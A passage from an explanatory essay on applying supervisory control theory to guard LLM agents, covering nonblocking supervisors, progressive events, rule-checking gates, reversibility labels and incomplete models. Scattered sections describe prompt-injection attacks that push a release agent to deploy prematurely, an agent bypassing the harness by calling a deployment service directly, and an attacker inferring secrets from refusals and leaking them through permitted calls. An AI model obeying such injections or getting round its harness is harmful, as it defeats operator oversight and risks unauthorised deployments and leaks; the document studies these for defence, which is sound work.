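The result is worse if the judgment and the review are uncontrollable, as they would be in practice. The supervisor can't prevent an approval, so it must prevent the agent from requesting a review. A patch that passes the judgment then can't reach a marked state. The supervisor can't prevent it from passing, so the state before the judgment is also unsafe. The deletions continue until the initial state is deleted too and only the six marked states remain in K↑, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists.

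Version 5 fixes the problem by dividing the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure still finishes the first phase by itself, but that phase only prepares the release. The agent then has to request publication, which the harness can refuse. If an incident occurs before publication, the release waits until the freeze ends. If the first phase is still in progress, the agent may instead abort the rollout. K↑ now contains every reachable state except the two forbidden ones, even if the judgment and the review are uncontrollable.

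The supervisor for version 5 forbids only one event that the net would otherwise allow, publishing during a freeze. An engineer could easily have written that rule by hand. Synthesis is more useful for version 4, where it shows that no rule for the harness could work. The first states it deletes are those with a rollout in progress, which points to the cause.

### From the net to the running system

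A supervisor that is safe on the net is useful only if the net matches the real system. Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over to the real system under four assumptions, and they give examples of what can go wrong if one fails.

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| A1. The initial state of the net describes the initial state of the real system. | The net starts with an approval that no human gave. |
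| A2. After every step of the real system, the state of the net still describes it. | The interface mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes a test copy. |
| A3. If the net is not in a forbidden state, the real system is safe. | The designer forgot to include credential leaks among the forbidden states. |
| A4(a). The agent cannot take a consequential action without passing the four checks. | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a command line. |
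| A4(b). The harness receives every relevant outside event and records it in the net. | An incident freezes releases, but nobody reports it to the harness. |

The proof follows the real system step by step. By A1, the net and the system match at the start. By A4, each later step is an action that passed the checks, an event the harness recorded, or an internal step such as the LLM's reasoning. By A2, the two still match after each of these steps. A safe supervisor never lets the net enter a forbidden state, so by A3 the real system stays safe.

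Designers have to ensure A1 and A3 when they write the net, and how to obtain a correct model is a large separate question. A2 depends on the harness, and Gu and Zhu consider the interface its most error-prone part. For A4(a), the operator can run the agent in a sandbox and keep the tools' credentials in a separate program, so the agent has no other way to use the tools.

A sandbox cannot ensure A4(b). The harness receives the responses to the calls it makes, and a designer can require all approvals to go through it, but incidents come from outside the harness. Before it allows a release, the harness could check with the source of freezes whether a freeze is in force. Its general alarm would not catch an incident reported late, because the event would still match an enabled transition.

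A2 also requires an action to take effect at the same moment as its transition in the net, with no outside event in between. If publishing in version 5 took several minutes, an incident could occur after the harness had allowed publishing but before the release went live. This is the same problem the rollout had in version 4. The two-phase design works only if the last step is effectively instantaneous, or if the infrastructure checks for a freeze again at the moment of publication.

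The theorem covers safety but not nonblocking. The assumptions require every step of the real system to have a counterpart in the net, but not the reverse, so the net may contain a path to a marked state that the real system can't follow. Suppose the net for the maintenance job includes the restore event, but the second backup is unreadable. All four assumptions can still hold, because the real system never takes a step that the net lacks. The job can always return to Idle in the net, but the real server may be permanently lost. To rule this out, the designer would also have to assume that the real system can follow the net's paths to marked states.

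The validator can cause a similar failure. It is not part of the net, so the proof that the net is nonblocking assumes that a call can happen whenever the net and the supervisor allow it. If the validator rejects every version of the only call that leads to a marked state, the agent cannot reach one.

### Tests with a script and with real models

Gu and Zhu also simulated the release agent under prompt injection, with a script in place of the LLM. A simulated injection made the script request a rollout immediately, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 0.5. Without an injection, the script proposed a legitimate step too early with probability 0.15 and the correct next step otherwise. They ran 10,000 episodes at each injection probability.

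The harness was compared with two alternatives, one that executed every request and one that used a simulated classifier. The classifier missed either 10 or 30 percent of the injected requests and never blocked a legitimate one. Even without any injections, about 15 percent of the episodes with the classifier ended in an unauthorised deployment, because the script sometimes requested a rollout too early. With the harness, no episode ended in an unauthorised deployment at any injection rate, and the agent completed every task. The harness refused about 1.5 legitimate but premature requests per episode.

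The zero follows from the design, because a rollout needs a token that is absent until approval. The simulation therefore tests only the third check, not the supervisor. The supervisor would matter if, say, an attacker told the agent to publish during a freeze. No incidents occurred in the simulation, and every test, review and rollout succeeded. The script also continued after each refusal, whereas Gu and Zhu note that a real LLM might abandon the task.

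Researchers have tested two related systems with real LLMs, though neither uses Gu and Zhu's supervisor. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with four models. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-max from 21.2 percent to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by only two percentage points. On AgentLAB, where attacks unfold over many steps, the attack success rate fell from 76.3 percent to 29.4 percent. These results support tracking permissions outside the LLM, but they do not show how well a supervisor would handle uncontrollable outcomes.

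*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to nonblocking supervision. It models the task as a game in which the agent chooses tool calls and the environment chooses their results. The system blocks any call that would leave the agent unable to finish the task within the rules. In the paper's example, an agent must check the distance before it books a trip and must not book a flight of less than 500 kilometres. It also can't declare the task finished before it has made a booking, unless it reaches a limit on the number of calls.

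Unlike a classical supervisor, MENTOR also suggests a call that would bring the agent closer to finishing. Anand and colleagues found that agents often repeated a blocked call when a guard gave them no such advice. In these cases, a permitted path to the end may exist, but the agent does not take it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, reports a similar gap between blocking unsafe actions and finishing tasks. In most settings, agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, even when enforcement stopped up to 94 percent of individually unsafe actions.

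Anand and colleagues measured reliability by running each task five times and counting it as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the rules every time. On a set of banking tasks, MENTOR's text feedback raised the success rate of the open model Qwen3 from 37 to 80 percent. The gains were smaller for some stronger models. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 64 to 72 percent on one set of tasks and from 23 to 26 percent on a set of retail tasks, a difference well within the margin of error.

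## Is the most permissive supervisor always the best one?

The supervisor built from K↑ forbids an event only if allowing it would make it impossible to stay safe or to keep a marked state reachable. It leaves every other decision to whoever runs the plant. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine with two recipes. The normal recipe takes one grinding step and two brewing steps, and the stronger one takes two grinding steps and three brewing steps. After the first grinding step, the supervisor allows both grinding and brewing, so the machine's next step determines the recipe. A supervisor that allowed only the normal recipe would be just as safe, but the machine could never make the stronger coffee.

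Leaving choices open also helps when circumstances change. Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015), in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, compute controllers that offer several actions at each step, in case an action becomes unavailable or somebody adds a constraint later. In their example, a robot has to reach a location in at most five moves on average, while a second robot may get in its way. Going south first takes 3.5 moves on average, and going east first and then south takes five. Both routes meet the limit, so the controller allows either first move, and the robot can still go east if the way south is closed.

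A most permissive supervisor is useful even to a designer who wants a stricter one. Every safe nonblocking supervisor allows only events that the most permissive one allows, so the designer can search among those events for a faster or cheaper supervisor without missing any.

This case for permissiveness assumes that the model contains everything the designer cares about. Marchand, Boivineau and Lafortune (2002), in *On Optimal Control of a Class of Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems*, point out that the basic theory treats all legal behaviours as equally good and all illegal ones as equally bad. But a designer usually prefers some legal behaviours to others.

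### Paths back that should not count

In a board game described by Ware and Malik, a computer player and an opponent take turns. The designer marks the states where the computer has won or the game has ended without a winner. A nonblocking supervisor then has to keep the computer out of positions where it is certain to lose.

Now suppose that someone outside the game can reset it at any time. If the computer can win or draw from the starting position, every other position also has a path to a marked state through a reset. The most permissive supervisor may therefore let the computer make a move that loses the game. This supervisor is nonblocking, but the designer wanted one that could finish the game properly without a reset.

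Ware and Malik's second example is a manufacturing cell with a machine that makes two types of product. A robot moves workpieces between the machine and two conveyors, and a switch lets the user choose which type to deliver. After the user changes the selection, at most one more product of the old type may leave the cell.

The most permissive nonblocking supervisor lets the machine make either type, whatever the user has selected. If the robot picks up a product of the wrong type, the supervisor can prevent it from putting the product on the output conveyor. The robot then holds the product until the user changes the switch. A marked state remains reachable because the user can always do this. The supervisor obeys the delivery rule, but the user has to select the type that the machine has already made.

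To exclude such solutions, Ware and Malik divide the events into *progressive* and *non-progressive* ones, independently of whether they are controllable or observable. Let Σp be the set of progressive events. A closed loop is *Σp-nonblocking* if every history s in L(S/G) has a continuation t such that

- st is in Lm(S/G), and
- t contains only events in Σp.

Non-progressive events can still occur, but the path to a marked state must not depend on them. The designer no longer makes the fairness assumption that they will eventually happen. Examples are the reset in the board game and the user's selections in the manufacturing cell.

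With this change, the cell's supervisor also keeps the machine from producing a second workpiece while another is on its way out. The user may change the selection at any moment, and only one product of the old type may leave after that, so a second could get stuck.

Deleting the selection events from the model instead would produce a supervisor designed for a user who never touches the switch, and test (a) would miss the problems that changing the selection can cause.

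In *Progressive events in supervisory control and compositional verification*, Ware and Malik (2014) report experiments on industrial-scale systems in which progressive events exposed problems that an ordinary nonblocking check had missed.

### Reducing the new property to the old one

Existing tools can check the new property if the engineer adds one automaton to the model. It has two states, p0 and p1, and only p1 is marked. It starts in p0 and moves to p1 on an event τ that appears nowhere else in the model. Every non-progressive event can occur in p0 and leaves the automaton there, but none can occur in p1. The automaton never restricts progressive events.

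The original system is Σp-nonblocking exactly when its combination with this automaton is nonblocking in the ordinary sense. Suppose the combination is nonblocking. After any history of the original system, the event τ can occur immediately, and from then on only progressive events are possible. The combination can still reach a marked state, so it must do so through progressive events alone.

Conversely, suppose every history of the original system has a progressive path to a marked state. The combination can follow this path whether it is in p0 or p1. If τ has not occurred by the end of the path, it can occur then. In either case, both parts of the combination end in marked states.

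The extra automaton doubles the number of states, but a check does not need it if the backward search in test (b) follows only progressive events. This restricted search examines fewer transitions than an ordinary one.

The reduction is less convenient for synthesis. If the supervisor could observe τ, it could wait for τ to remove the non-progressive events that make a step risky, and only then allow the step. Those events never go away in the real plant, so the modeller has to make τ unobservable, which requires the slower algorithms for partial observation.

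Ware and Malik also give a direct algorithm for plants whose real events are all observable. The algorithm keeps test (a), which covers every uncontrollable event, but restricts test (b) to progressive paths. A single most permissive supervisor still exists, because a progressive path inside one recoverable set remains available in the union of that set and another recoverable set.

Other ways to exclude unwanted paths can lose this advantage. Under the property *nonblocking under control*, an uncontrollable event does not count toward the path if a controllable event is possible in the same state. The idea is that a controller sends commands so quickly that the plant is unlikely to act first.

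Suppose a job can enter either of two unmarked states, x and y. Command c leads from x to y, command d leads back, and an uncontrollable event *done* leads from both to a marked state. If a supervisor forbids c, *done* counts in x, and if it forbids d, *done* counts in y. Either supervisor meets the requirement, but one that allows both commands does not, because *done* then counts in neither state. There is no single best solution, so the designer has to choose which command to forbid.

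### When the way back is a human

One can infer a consequence for AI agents, which Ware and Malik do not discuss. Suppose an agent runs the variant of the maintenance job that has a restore event, and only a human can restore the server. Ordinary synthesis forbids nothing in this variant, so the agent is allowed to lose the server repeatedly, as long as a human can restore it each time.

If the designer makes restore non-progressive, the backward search no longer reaches Lost, so the supervisor forbids delete, as it does for the original job. This protects the human from having to rescue the server, but it also prevents the agent from installing upgrades.

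Not every human action should be non-progressive. In the release agent that Gu and Zhu describe, a human approves or rejects each patch. If both decisions were non-progressive, no valid path would lead from a review to the end of the task, so the supervisor would have to keep the agent from requesting reviews. Reviewing patches is part of the normal workflow, unlike restoring a lost server, which repairs damage.

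The choice of marked states also matters. If "handed to a human" is marked, an agent that has lost the server can reach a marked state by reporting the loss. Making restore non-progressive doesn't prevent this, because that path doesn't include a restore. The designer would have to forbid Lost explicitly or leave handovers from Lost unmarked.

### Putting a price on behaviour

Some preferences concern cost rather than which paths count. Sengupta and Lafortune addressed these in *An optimal control theory for discrete event systems* (1998), which looks for the best supervisor among the acceptable ones according to a numerical measure. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal supervisory control of discrete event systems for cyclic tasks*, describe the two kinds of cost in this framework:

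- An *occurrence cost* arises when an event happens. It can represent the energy that the event uses, for example.
- A *disable cost* arises when the supervisor forbids a controllable event that could otherwise have happened.

The supervisor must minimise the worst-case total cost of reaching a marked state. A high cost for disabling events favours a permissive supervisor, but a stricter one can be better when disabling has a low cost and some legal routes have a high one. Marchand and colleagues extended the framework to supervisors that cannot observe every event. When several hidden sequences are possible, their method uses the highest cost among them.

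For a system that repeats its task forever, the total cost usually grows without limit, so the supervisor has to minimise an average instead. Lv and colleagues show why the choice of average matters, using a system that leaves a marked state through event a and returns through event b. In between, it can repeat a low-cost but useless event c. A supervisor that minimises the average cost per event can have the system perform c once in the first round, twice in the second, three times in the third and so on. The average falls toward the cost of c, and the system keeps returning to the marked state, but it spends more and more of its time on useless work. Lv and colleagues therefore divide the total cost by the number of completed tasks.

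Dräger and colleagues penalize only restrictions. The designer assigns a penalty to each action the controller might disallow, and the method looks for a controller that satisfies the requirement with the lowest total penalty. This search is NP-hard, unlike the search for K↑.

### An agent that tries again

In the classical theory, a forbidden event does not occur, whereas an LLM agent may respond to a refusal with another request, which requires another model call. Gu and Zhu call this the *replanning closed loop* and use the expected number of calls or refusals to measure how much a supervisor hinders the agent.

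A small example shows that the most permissive supervisor can hinder the agent more than a stricter one. At the start, the agent can go directly to its goal or enter a room first. In the room, it can perform an unsafe act or leave for the goal. The supervisor can refuse any of these actions.

The agent proposes to enter the room with probability a and to go directly to the goal with probability 1 − a. Once in the room, it proposes to perform the unsafe act with probability b and to leave with probability 1 − b. These probabilities stay the same after a refusal.

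The room itself is safe, so the most permissive supervisor lets the agent enter and refuses only the unsafe act. Each call in the room succeeds with probability 1 − b, so the agent needs 1/(1 − b) calls on average to leave. It always makes one call at the start, and it enters the room with probability a. The expected total is

1 + a/(1 − b).

A stricter supervisor also refuses to let the agent enter the room. Each call at the start then succeeds with probability 1 − a, so the expected total is

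1/(1 − a).

Subtracting 1 from both totals leaves a/(1 − b) and a/(1 − a). The stricter supervisor therefore needs fewer calls exactly when b is greater than a.

If one counts only refusals, the expected totals are ab/(1 − b) for the most permissive supervisor and a/(1 − a) for the stricter one. This can change which supervisor is better:

| a | b | Calls, most permissive | Calls, stricter | Refusals, most permissive | Refusals, stricter |
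|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 51 | 2 | 49.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 100 | 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent almost always proposes the unsafe act once it is in the room. This could happen if a hidden instruction to perform that act stays in its context. As b approaches 1, the expected number of calls grows without limit under the most permissive supervisor but stays at two under the stricter one.

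In the second row, the agent nearly always tries to enter the room but behaves well inside, so keeping it out causes many unnecessary refusals. In the third row, the stricter supervisor causes more refusals but uses fewer calls, because the detour through the room takes an extra successful call.

Allowing more actions never increases the expected number of calls in a single visit to a state. A stricter supervisor can therefore reduce the total number of calls only by keeping the agent out of states where it is likely to make many requests that the harness must refuse.

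An operator would probably limit the number of calls, so the difference would show up as failed tasks. With a limit of N calls, the agent fails with probability abᴺ⁻¹ under the most permissive supervisor and aᴺ under the stricter one. For a = 0.5, b = 0.99 and N = 20, these probabilities are about 41 percent and one in a million.

### Choosing the cheapest safe supervisor

For larger systems, Gu and Zhu compute J(x), the lowest expected cost of finishing from state x under any safe nonblocking supervisor. A refusal costs 1, and a permitted call costs c, which is 1 if one counts all calls and 0 if one counts only refusals. Consider an event that leads from x to y and that the most permissive supervisor allows. The cheapest supervisor allows it exactly when

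c + J(y) ≤ 1 + J(x).

The left side is the expected cost of permitting the call and continuing from y, and the right side is the cost of refusing it and continuing from x. If we count all calls, the rule simplifies to J(y) ≤ J(x), so the supervisor permits only calls that do not increase the expected number of calls remaining.

In the first row of the table, J is 100 in the room and 2 at the start, so the supervisor refuses entry. In the second row, J is about 1.01 in the room and 2 at the start, so it permits entry.

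The values of J depend on which events the supervisor allows, and the supervisor's choices depend on J. Dynamic programming solves for both together, in time polynomial in the number of states of the model. Several supervisors may tie for the lowest values of J. For example, letting the agent read a file may use one call and leave the state unchanged, just as refusing would. The rule allows the call in such cases, which gives a single most permissive supervisor among those tied.

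To use the rule, the designer has to estimate how likely the agent is to propose each call. A wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the rule only removes events from those the most permissive supervisor allows, and all of those are safe whatever the agent proposes.

The supervisor also remains nonblocking if the estimate gives a positive probability to every call that the most permissive supervisor allows. The rule then leaves a path from every state to the end of the task, whatever the true probabilities are.

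A wrong estimate can still add many calls. Suppose the true values are a = 0.99 and b = 0.01, but the designer estimates a = 0.5 and b = 0.99. The designer then follows the rule and chooses the stricter supervisor, and the agent needs 100 calls on average instead of two.

Gu and Zhu also apply the rule to the release agent, which can run the tests and the security scan in either order. They assume that after the tests, but before the scan, the agent requests a premature rollout with probability h. The harness always refuses this request, but each attempt uses up a call. Making the agent run the scan first avoids the problem, but the harness must then refuse some requests to start with the tests.

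With the other assumed probabilities, fixing the order adds about 1.2 refusals before the first check. It reduces total refusals when h is greater than 43/60, or about 72 percent. The net reduction is about 3.2 refusals per run at h = 0.9 and about 23 at h = 0.98. If the agent is equally likely to make premature requests after either check, fixing the order saves no refusals, and the most permissive supervisor already leads to the fewest.

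One extra place in the Petri net is enough to ensure that the scan comes before the tests. The scan puts a token there, and the tests can't start without it.

These savings depend on two assumptions about the agent. The first is that its probabilities depend only on the current state, so a refusal does not change them. A real LLM might instead learn from the error or repeat the same request every time.

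The second assumption is that the harness does not tell the agent which calls the supervisor allows. An agent with this information could avoid many refusals, and the formulas would no longer apply. MENTOR takes this approach by suggesting a useful next call after it blocks one. But the information could also help an attacker. A hidden instruction can make the agent request a protected action, infer something confidential from the refusal and leak it through a later call that the harness permits. With a list of permitted calls, the attacker could learn at once what would otherwise take many refusals.

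## What must be known about an agent's world before this can work?

Synthesis requires a model of everything the plant could do. An engineer can write one for a release workflow with 18 transitions, but many agents have more tools and work in surroundings that nobody has fully described. Many guards for agents skip the model and check each tool call against a list of rules. Such a guard can enforce many useful policies, but it cannot enforce nonblocking.

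### What a rule-checker can enforce

Suppose two servers have run the maintenance job and produced the same log: stage, delete, restart, ok. Only the first server has another backup elsewhere, so somebody could have restored it if the restart had failed. The job is nonblocking on the first server and blocking on the second, but a guard that sees only the log has to make the same decision on both. Allowing the next delete may lose the second server for good, while forbidding it needlessly keeps the first from being upgraded.

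A single run can neither satisfy nor violate nonblocking, because the property depends on what else could have happened. Many rule languages describe only single runs. In linear temporal logic, for example, a system meets a requirement if all its runs do. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives "there is always a way to reach the 'reset' state" as a property that this logic cannot express.

No requirement on single runs can hold for exactly the nonblocking systems, as a small version of the maintenance job shows. Suppose its only events are stage, unstage and edit, where edit leaves the job in Staged. This job is nonblocking, but without unstage it would be blocking, because once staged it could never return to Idle. Every run of the job without unstage is also a run of the original small job, so the blocking job meets any requirement that all runs of the nonblocking one meet.

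Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, determines which policies a guard can enforce if it acts before each call. A policy here is a set of permitted infinite sequences of actions. For each action that the agent proposes, a *gate* looks at the actions executed so far and then allows the new one, blocks it or replaces it. The gate enforces a policy if it has two properties:

- *Soundness*: whatever the agent proposes, the executed actions never violate the policy.
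- *Transparency*: if the agent's proposals comply with the policy, the gate changes none of them.

In a *safety* policy, every violation becomes definite after finitely many actions. A history is good as long as no violation has become definite. Ray proves that a gate can enforce a nonempty policy if and only if it is a safety policy and the gate can recognise its good histories.

The gates in this theorem can store a fixed number of values and keep separate counters, such as one for each recipient and day. They can therefore cap daily transfers to each recipient, or stop all messages after the user revokes access. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients also requires judging the content of each email, and the theorem covers such a rule only if the gate receives correct judgments.

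One half of the proof constructs a gate that tracks the history and refuses exactly those actions that would stop the history from being good. For the other half, suppose a policy forbids some infinite sequence even though every finite beginning could still be extended to a sequence the policy allows. By transparency, the gate has to allow each step, so the agent can carry out the whole forbidden sequence. Ray's example is a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was going to confirm.

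### Turning nonblocking into a rule

A plant model lets the designer replace nonblocking with a policy that a gate can enforce. Once synthesis has found K↑, "never leave K↑" is a safety policy, because any violation happens at a definite step. The gate can tell whether a history is in K↑ by tracking the plant's state. Of the two servers, only the one with the second backup has BackupDeleted in K↑, so only its gate allows delete.

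Ray's gates can block every item in the sequence, whereas a harness cannot block a tool's result. "The server is never in Lost" is also a safety policy with recognisable good histories, but a harness that enforced only this rule would allow restart and then be unable to block fail. A harness that enforces K↑ has to observe the results but never needs to block one.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that works without a plant model. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. For example, a rule can require the user to confirm a transfer if the recipient is not a verified family member. In tests with agents that run code, the rules prevented over 90 percent of unsafe executions and added only milliseconds of delay. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught about 87 percent of the risky code.

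An AgentSpec rule could also stop every delete in the maintenance job, and the synthesised supervisor does no more than that. But whoever writes the rule has to work out that delete is the event to forbid. The rule becomes needlessly strict if somebody later adds a second backup, and it no longer prevents the loss if the server starts deleting backups by itself. Gu and Zhu point out that neither AgentSpec nor ProbGuard, a monitor based on a learned probabilistic model, computes its policy from a workflow model with uncontrollable events.

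*Shields*, which are gates around a machine-learning system that chooses actions, are closer to supervisors. According to Ray, they assume a finite model of the environment and a reliable way to check its state. A shield that only avoids forbidden states would keep the plant in K*, where it can still get stuck. To guarantee a way to finish, the designer would have to use K↑ instead.

### Labels for actions that can be undone

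To build a plant model for an agent, somebody has to find out what each tool call changes and what leads back. Three papers record part of this information by sorting actions into classes. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use classes R0 to R4. The tiers T1 to T5 come from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, and apply only to calls that change something. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use the letters I, R, K and X. The three schemes roughly correspond:

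| What is possible after the action | R0–R4 | T1–T5 | I, R, K, X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing outside the agent has changed | R0 | – | I |
| Exact restoration | R1 | T1, or T2 if a stated condition holds | R |
| Compensation, such as a cancellation with a fee | R2 | T3 | K |
| Recovery only with a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | R3 | – | X, if the cost is prohibitive |
| No recovery | R4 | T4, T5 | X |

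Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for R1: the earlier state must be fully recorded, the agent must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup therefore cannot make an email to a customer reversible.

POLAR assigns scores instead of allowing or blocking each tier. Before a call, it searches for a sequence of further calls that would undo that call. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if it finds no sequence with a score of at least 0.80. A cancellation fee lowers the score, and an irreversible step reduces it to zero.

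Zhai and colleagues consider users who change a request while the agent is working on it. If an earlier action conflicts with the new request, the agent can undo a reversible action exactly. A compensable action causes some loss that better planning cannot avoid, and an irreversible one prevents the agent from fully satisfying the new request. Only changing the tools or the workflow can reduce these losses, for example by adding a way to cancel or by leaving irreversible steps until later.

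All these labels depend on human judgment. Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to label 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were higher. The labels also differed from classes based on the tools' own hints, such as "read-only" and "destructive", for 118 of 481 tools. The disagreement is too large for a designer to copy the labels into a plant model without checking them, though neither comparison shows which label is right.

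POLAR needs a human curator to write the labels for each domain. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four models but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for Qwen3.5-27B, which had scored highest without a guard. Kang and colleagues caution that task reward does not measure prevented harm, and that an undo sequence is a hypothesis rather than proof that recovery would succeed.

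Zhai and colleagues used simulated tools that were already labeled. In 1,008 runs, starting over wasted 14.6 times as many steps as returning to the point just before the first conflict, with similar quality. This shows that correct labels are useful, but the experiment could not test whether anyone can label real tools correctly.

### Why a label per action is not enough

Even a correct label of "reversible" or "irreversible" doesn't settle whether to allow an action, because nonblocking depends on the state the action leads to. In the variant of the maintenance job where the server deletes backups by itself, the action stage has an exact inverse, unstage, so it would be labeled reversible. Synthesis still forbade it, because the server may delete the backup first. Sending a letter is irreversible, but if it completes the task, it leads to a marked state, so there is no reason to forbid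 it.

The right label can also change from one state to the next. If a file has two copies, deleting one is reversible because the other remains, but deleting the last copy is not. Counting labels does not solve this problem. Zhai and colleagues define a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of its tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse. A task with nine such tools and one irreversible tool has a ratio of 0.9 whether the irreversible tool completes the task or makes it impossible to finish.

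Waghmare and Sufi found similar problems with real software. They had labelled a commit in Git, a version control program, as R1 because a reset can undo it. The reset worked in an ordinary repository, but during an unfinished merge it lost the record that a merge was in progress. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved draft from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

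Other people's work can also make an undo harmful. When Waghmare and Sufi restored an earlier version of a file, they also erased a paragraph that somebody else had added since. A merge procedure preserved the new paragraph, but it left the file unchanged if both edits affected the same line. In a plant model, the other person's edit would be an uncontrollable event that leads to a state where restoring the earlier version is no longer acceptable.

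Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, describe an assistant that proposes meeting times and then sends invitations. If the proposals turn out to rest on outdated calendars, the software can roll back that step and find new times, but the invitations still contain the old one. DART therefore permits a local rollback only to a point that meets four conditions:

- *Decidable*: the system can identify exactly which subtask failed.
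- *Closed*: the subtask had reached a complete handoff.
- *Separable*: repeating the work from there does not reopen unrelated work.
- *Controllable*: the rules on side effects permit the rollback. This is a different meaning from the one in supervisory control.

DART also blocks a rollback if later, committed work has used the subtask's output. It handled all the tested cases of this kind in three domains, whereas restoring the start of the subtask, without these checks, failed. If DART finds no suitable rollback point, it reruns the whole task, but a rerun cannot recall invitations that people have already read. Humans must review the possible rollback points beforehand. *AgentRewind* (2026) notes that DART is less applicable to open-ended agents because it needs explicit control flow.

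Testing an undo in many states gives better evidence than a label does. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that modify their own harnesses. If an agent changes a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, for example, one program has to save the old value beforehand and another has to restore it. The researchers run each pair from 40 hidden starting states, in two groups of 20, and require at least 19 successes in each group.

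In 600 tasks, agents produced 197 useful modifications that failed this test. An algorithm with privileged information found a working recovery for 48 of them with a basic set of recovery operations and for 191 with a larger set. Whether a change is recoverable therefore depends on which operations are available afterward, just as Lost has a way out only if the plant includes restore. These tests run the recovery immediately after the change, so they do not cover events that might happen in between.

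Sometimes the agent does not know which state it is in. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studies failures in which a change such as a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost. Two small open models completed 83.5 percent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation was lost in one of those tasks, they recovered 46.7 percent of the time. With simple retries, 53.3 percent of all trials produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

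If a payment is a hidden event, the supervisor cannot observe whether it happened, so its state estimate contains both "paid" and "not paid". The supervisor cannot tell from a label such as "compensable" whether to pay again. If the server recognises a repeated request by its key, retrying is safe in both states. There were no duplicates on the three services in the test set that supported such keys.

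### Working with an incomplete model

*Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* replaces the plant model with three finite sets of strings:

- D contains histories that somebody has observed.
- Dm contains observed histories that ended in a marked state.
- D⁻ contains histories that the designer knows to be impossible.

Many different plants can be consistent with these sets, and the supervisor has to work for all of them. Let K contain the strings in Dm that the requirement permits. If K is not empty, a marking nonblocking supervisor that achieves K exists for every consistent plant if and only if

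sσ ∈ pre(K) ∪ D⁻ for every s in pre(K) and every uncontrollable event σ.

This is the usual controllability condition, except that every uncontrollable event counts as possible until the designer rules it out. The condition is necessary because one of the plants consistent with what the designer knows can do everything the designer has not ruled out.

Suppose the log of the maintenance job contains a thousand successful upgrades and no failures. If K includes "stage delete restart ok", the condition is still not met unless the designer knows that fail cannot follow restart. If K contains only "stage unstage", the designer has to rule out ok and fail after each of its three prefixes. These six strings are easy to exclude because ok and fail cannot occur without a restart. The supervisor then allows one round of staging and withdrawing, after which it forbids staging because K contains no history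 longer than that.

More observations do not always help, because a larger K has more prefixes to check. The designer's knowledge of impossible events must match the observed histories. If this condition fails, the designer can look for a smaller K that satisfies it.

A supervisor can also model only the near future. Under *limited lookahead*, which Chung, Lafortune and Lin introduced in 1992, the supervisor projects the next N events after every step and computes which of them it can safely allow. *Limited Lookahead Policies for the Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Moulton, Marasco and Rudie, 2020) explains that this suits plants that are very large or change while they run.

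The supervisor must also decide how to treat sequences whose outcome lies beyond the N events. An optimistic supervisor assumes that they will end well, so it never forbids anything that the most permissive supervisor allows, but it may enter a state from which it can no longer prevent a violation. A conservative supervisor assumes that they will end badly, so it may forbid too much, but if it finds a safe option at the start, it always has one later.

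If the designer forbids Lost in the maintenance job with the restore event, an optimistic supervisor with N = 2 allows delete in Staged because its lookahead includes "delete restart" but not the possible failure. In BackupDeleted its lookahead includes the failure, but by then it must either risk Lost or leave the job stuck. A conservative supervisor with N = 2 does not even allow staging. With N = 3, both make the same decisions as the supervisor built from K↑.

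If safety is the only requirement and no sequence of uncontrollable events can continue forever, N needs to exceed the longest such sequence by at most two. Nonblocking can require a much larger N. In an air traffic example with at most five aircraft, Moulton and colleagues calculate that an optimistic supervisor needs to look at least 29 events ahead. For a conservative supervisor, their method gives a bound, 33, only after they mark all the safe states. An agent's supervisor would have to predict the possible results of that many steps, which may be as difficult as writing the full model.

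Even a complete model can be wrong. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, add transitions to a plant and check whether the supervisor still keeps it safe. For one machine and a buffer that holds one part, there are 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of extra transitions, most of them physically impossible. The researchers therefore asked an LLM, GPT-5.2, which transitions could represent realistic faults. It listed 18, and the supervisor kept the plant safe even with 15 of them present at once. The supervisor failed if an unload command appeared to work but left the part in the buffer, because the supervisor then let in another part and the buffer overflowed.

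This guarantee covers only safety, and only under the faults on the LLM's list. A safety check needs to consider only extra transitions, since removing a transition cannot make a forbidden state reachable. A robustness check for nonblocking would also have to consider missing transitions, as the example of the unreadable backup showed.

### The case of a shell tool

A more basic objection is that an open-ended world has no finite list of events. For example, an agent with a shell can run any text as a command. It can delete a file, schedule a deletion for tomorrow or run a script it wrote a minute ago. No engineer can list all the possible commands, let alone their results.

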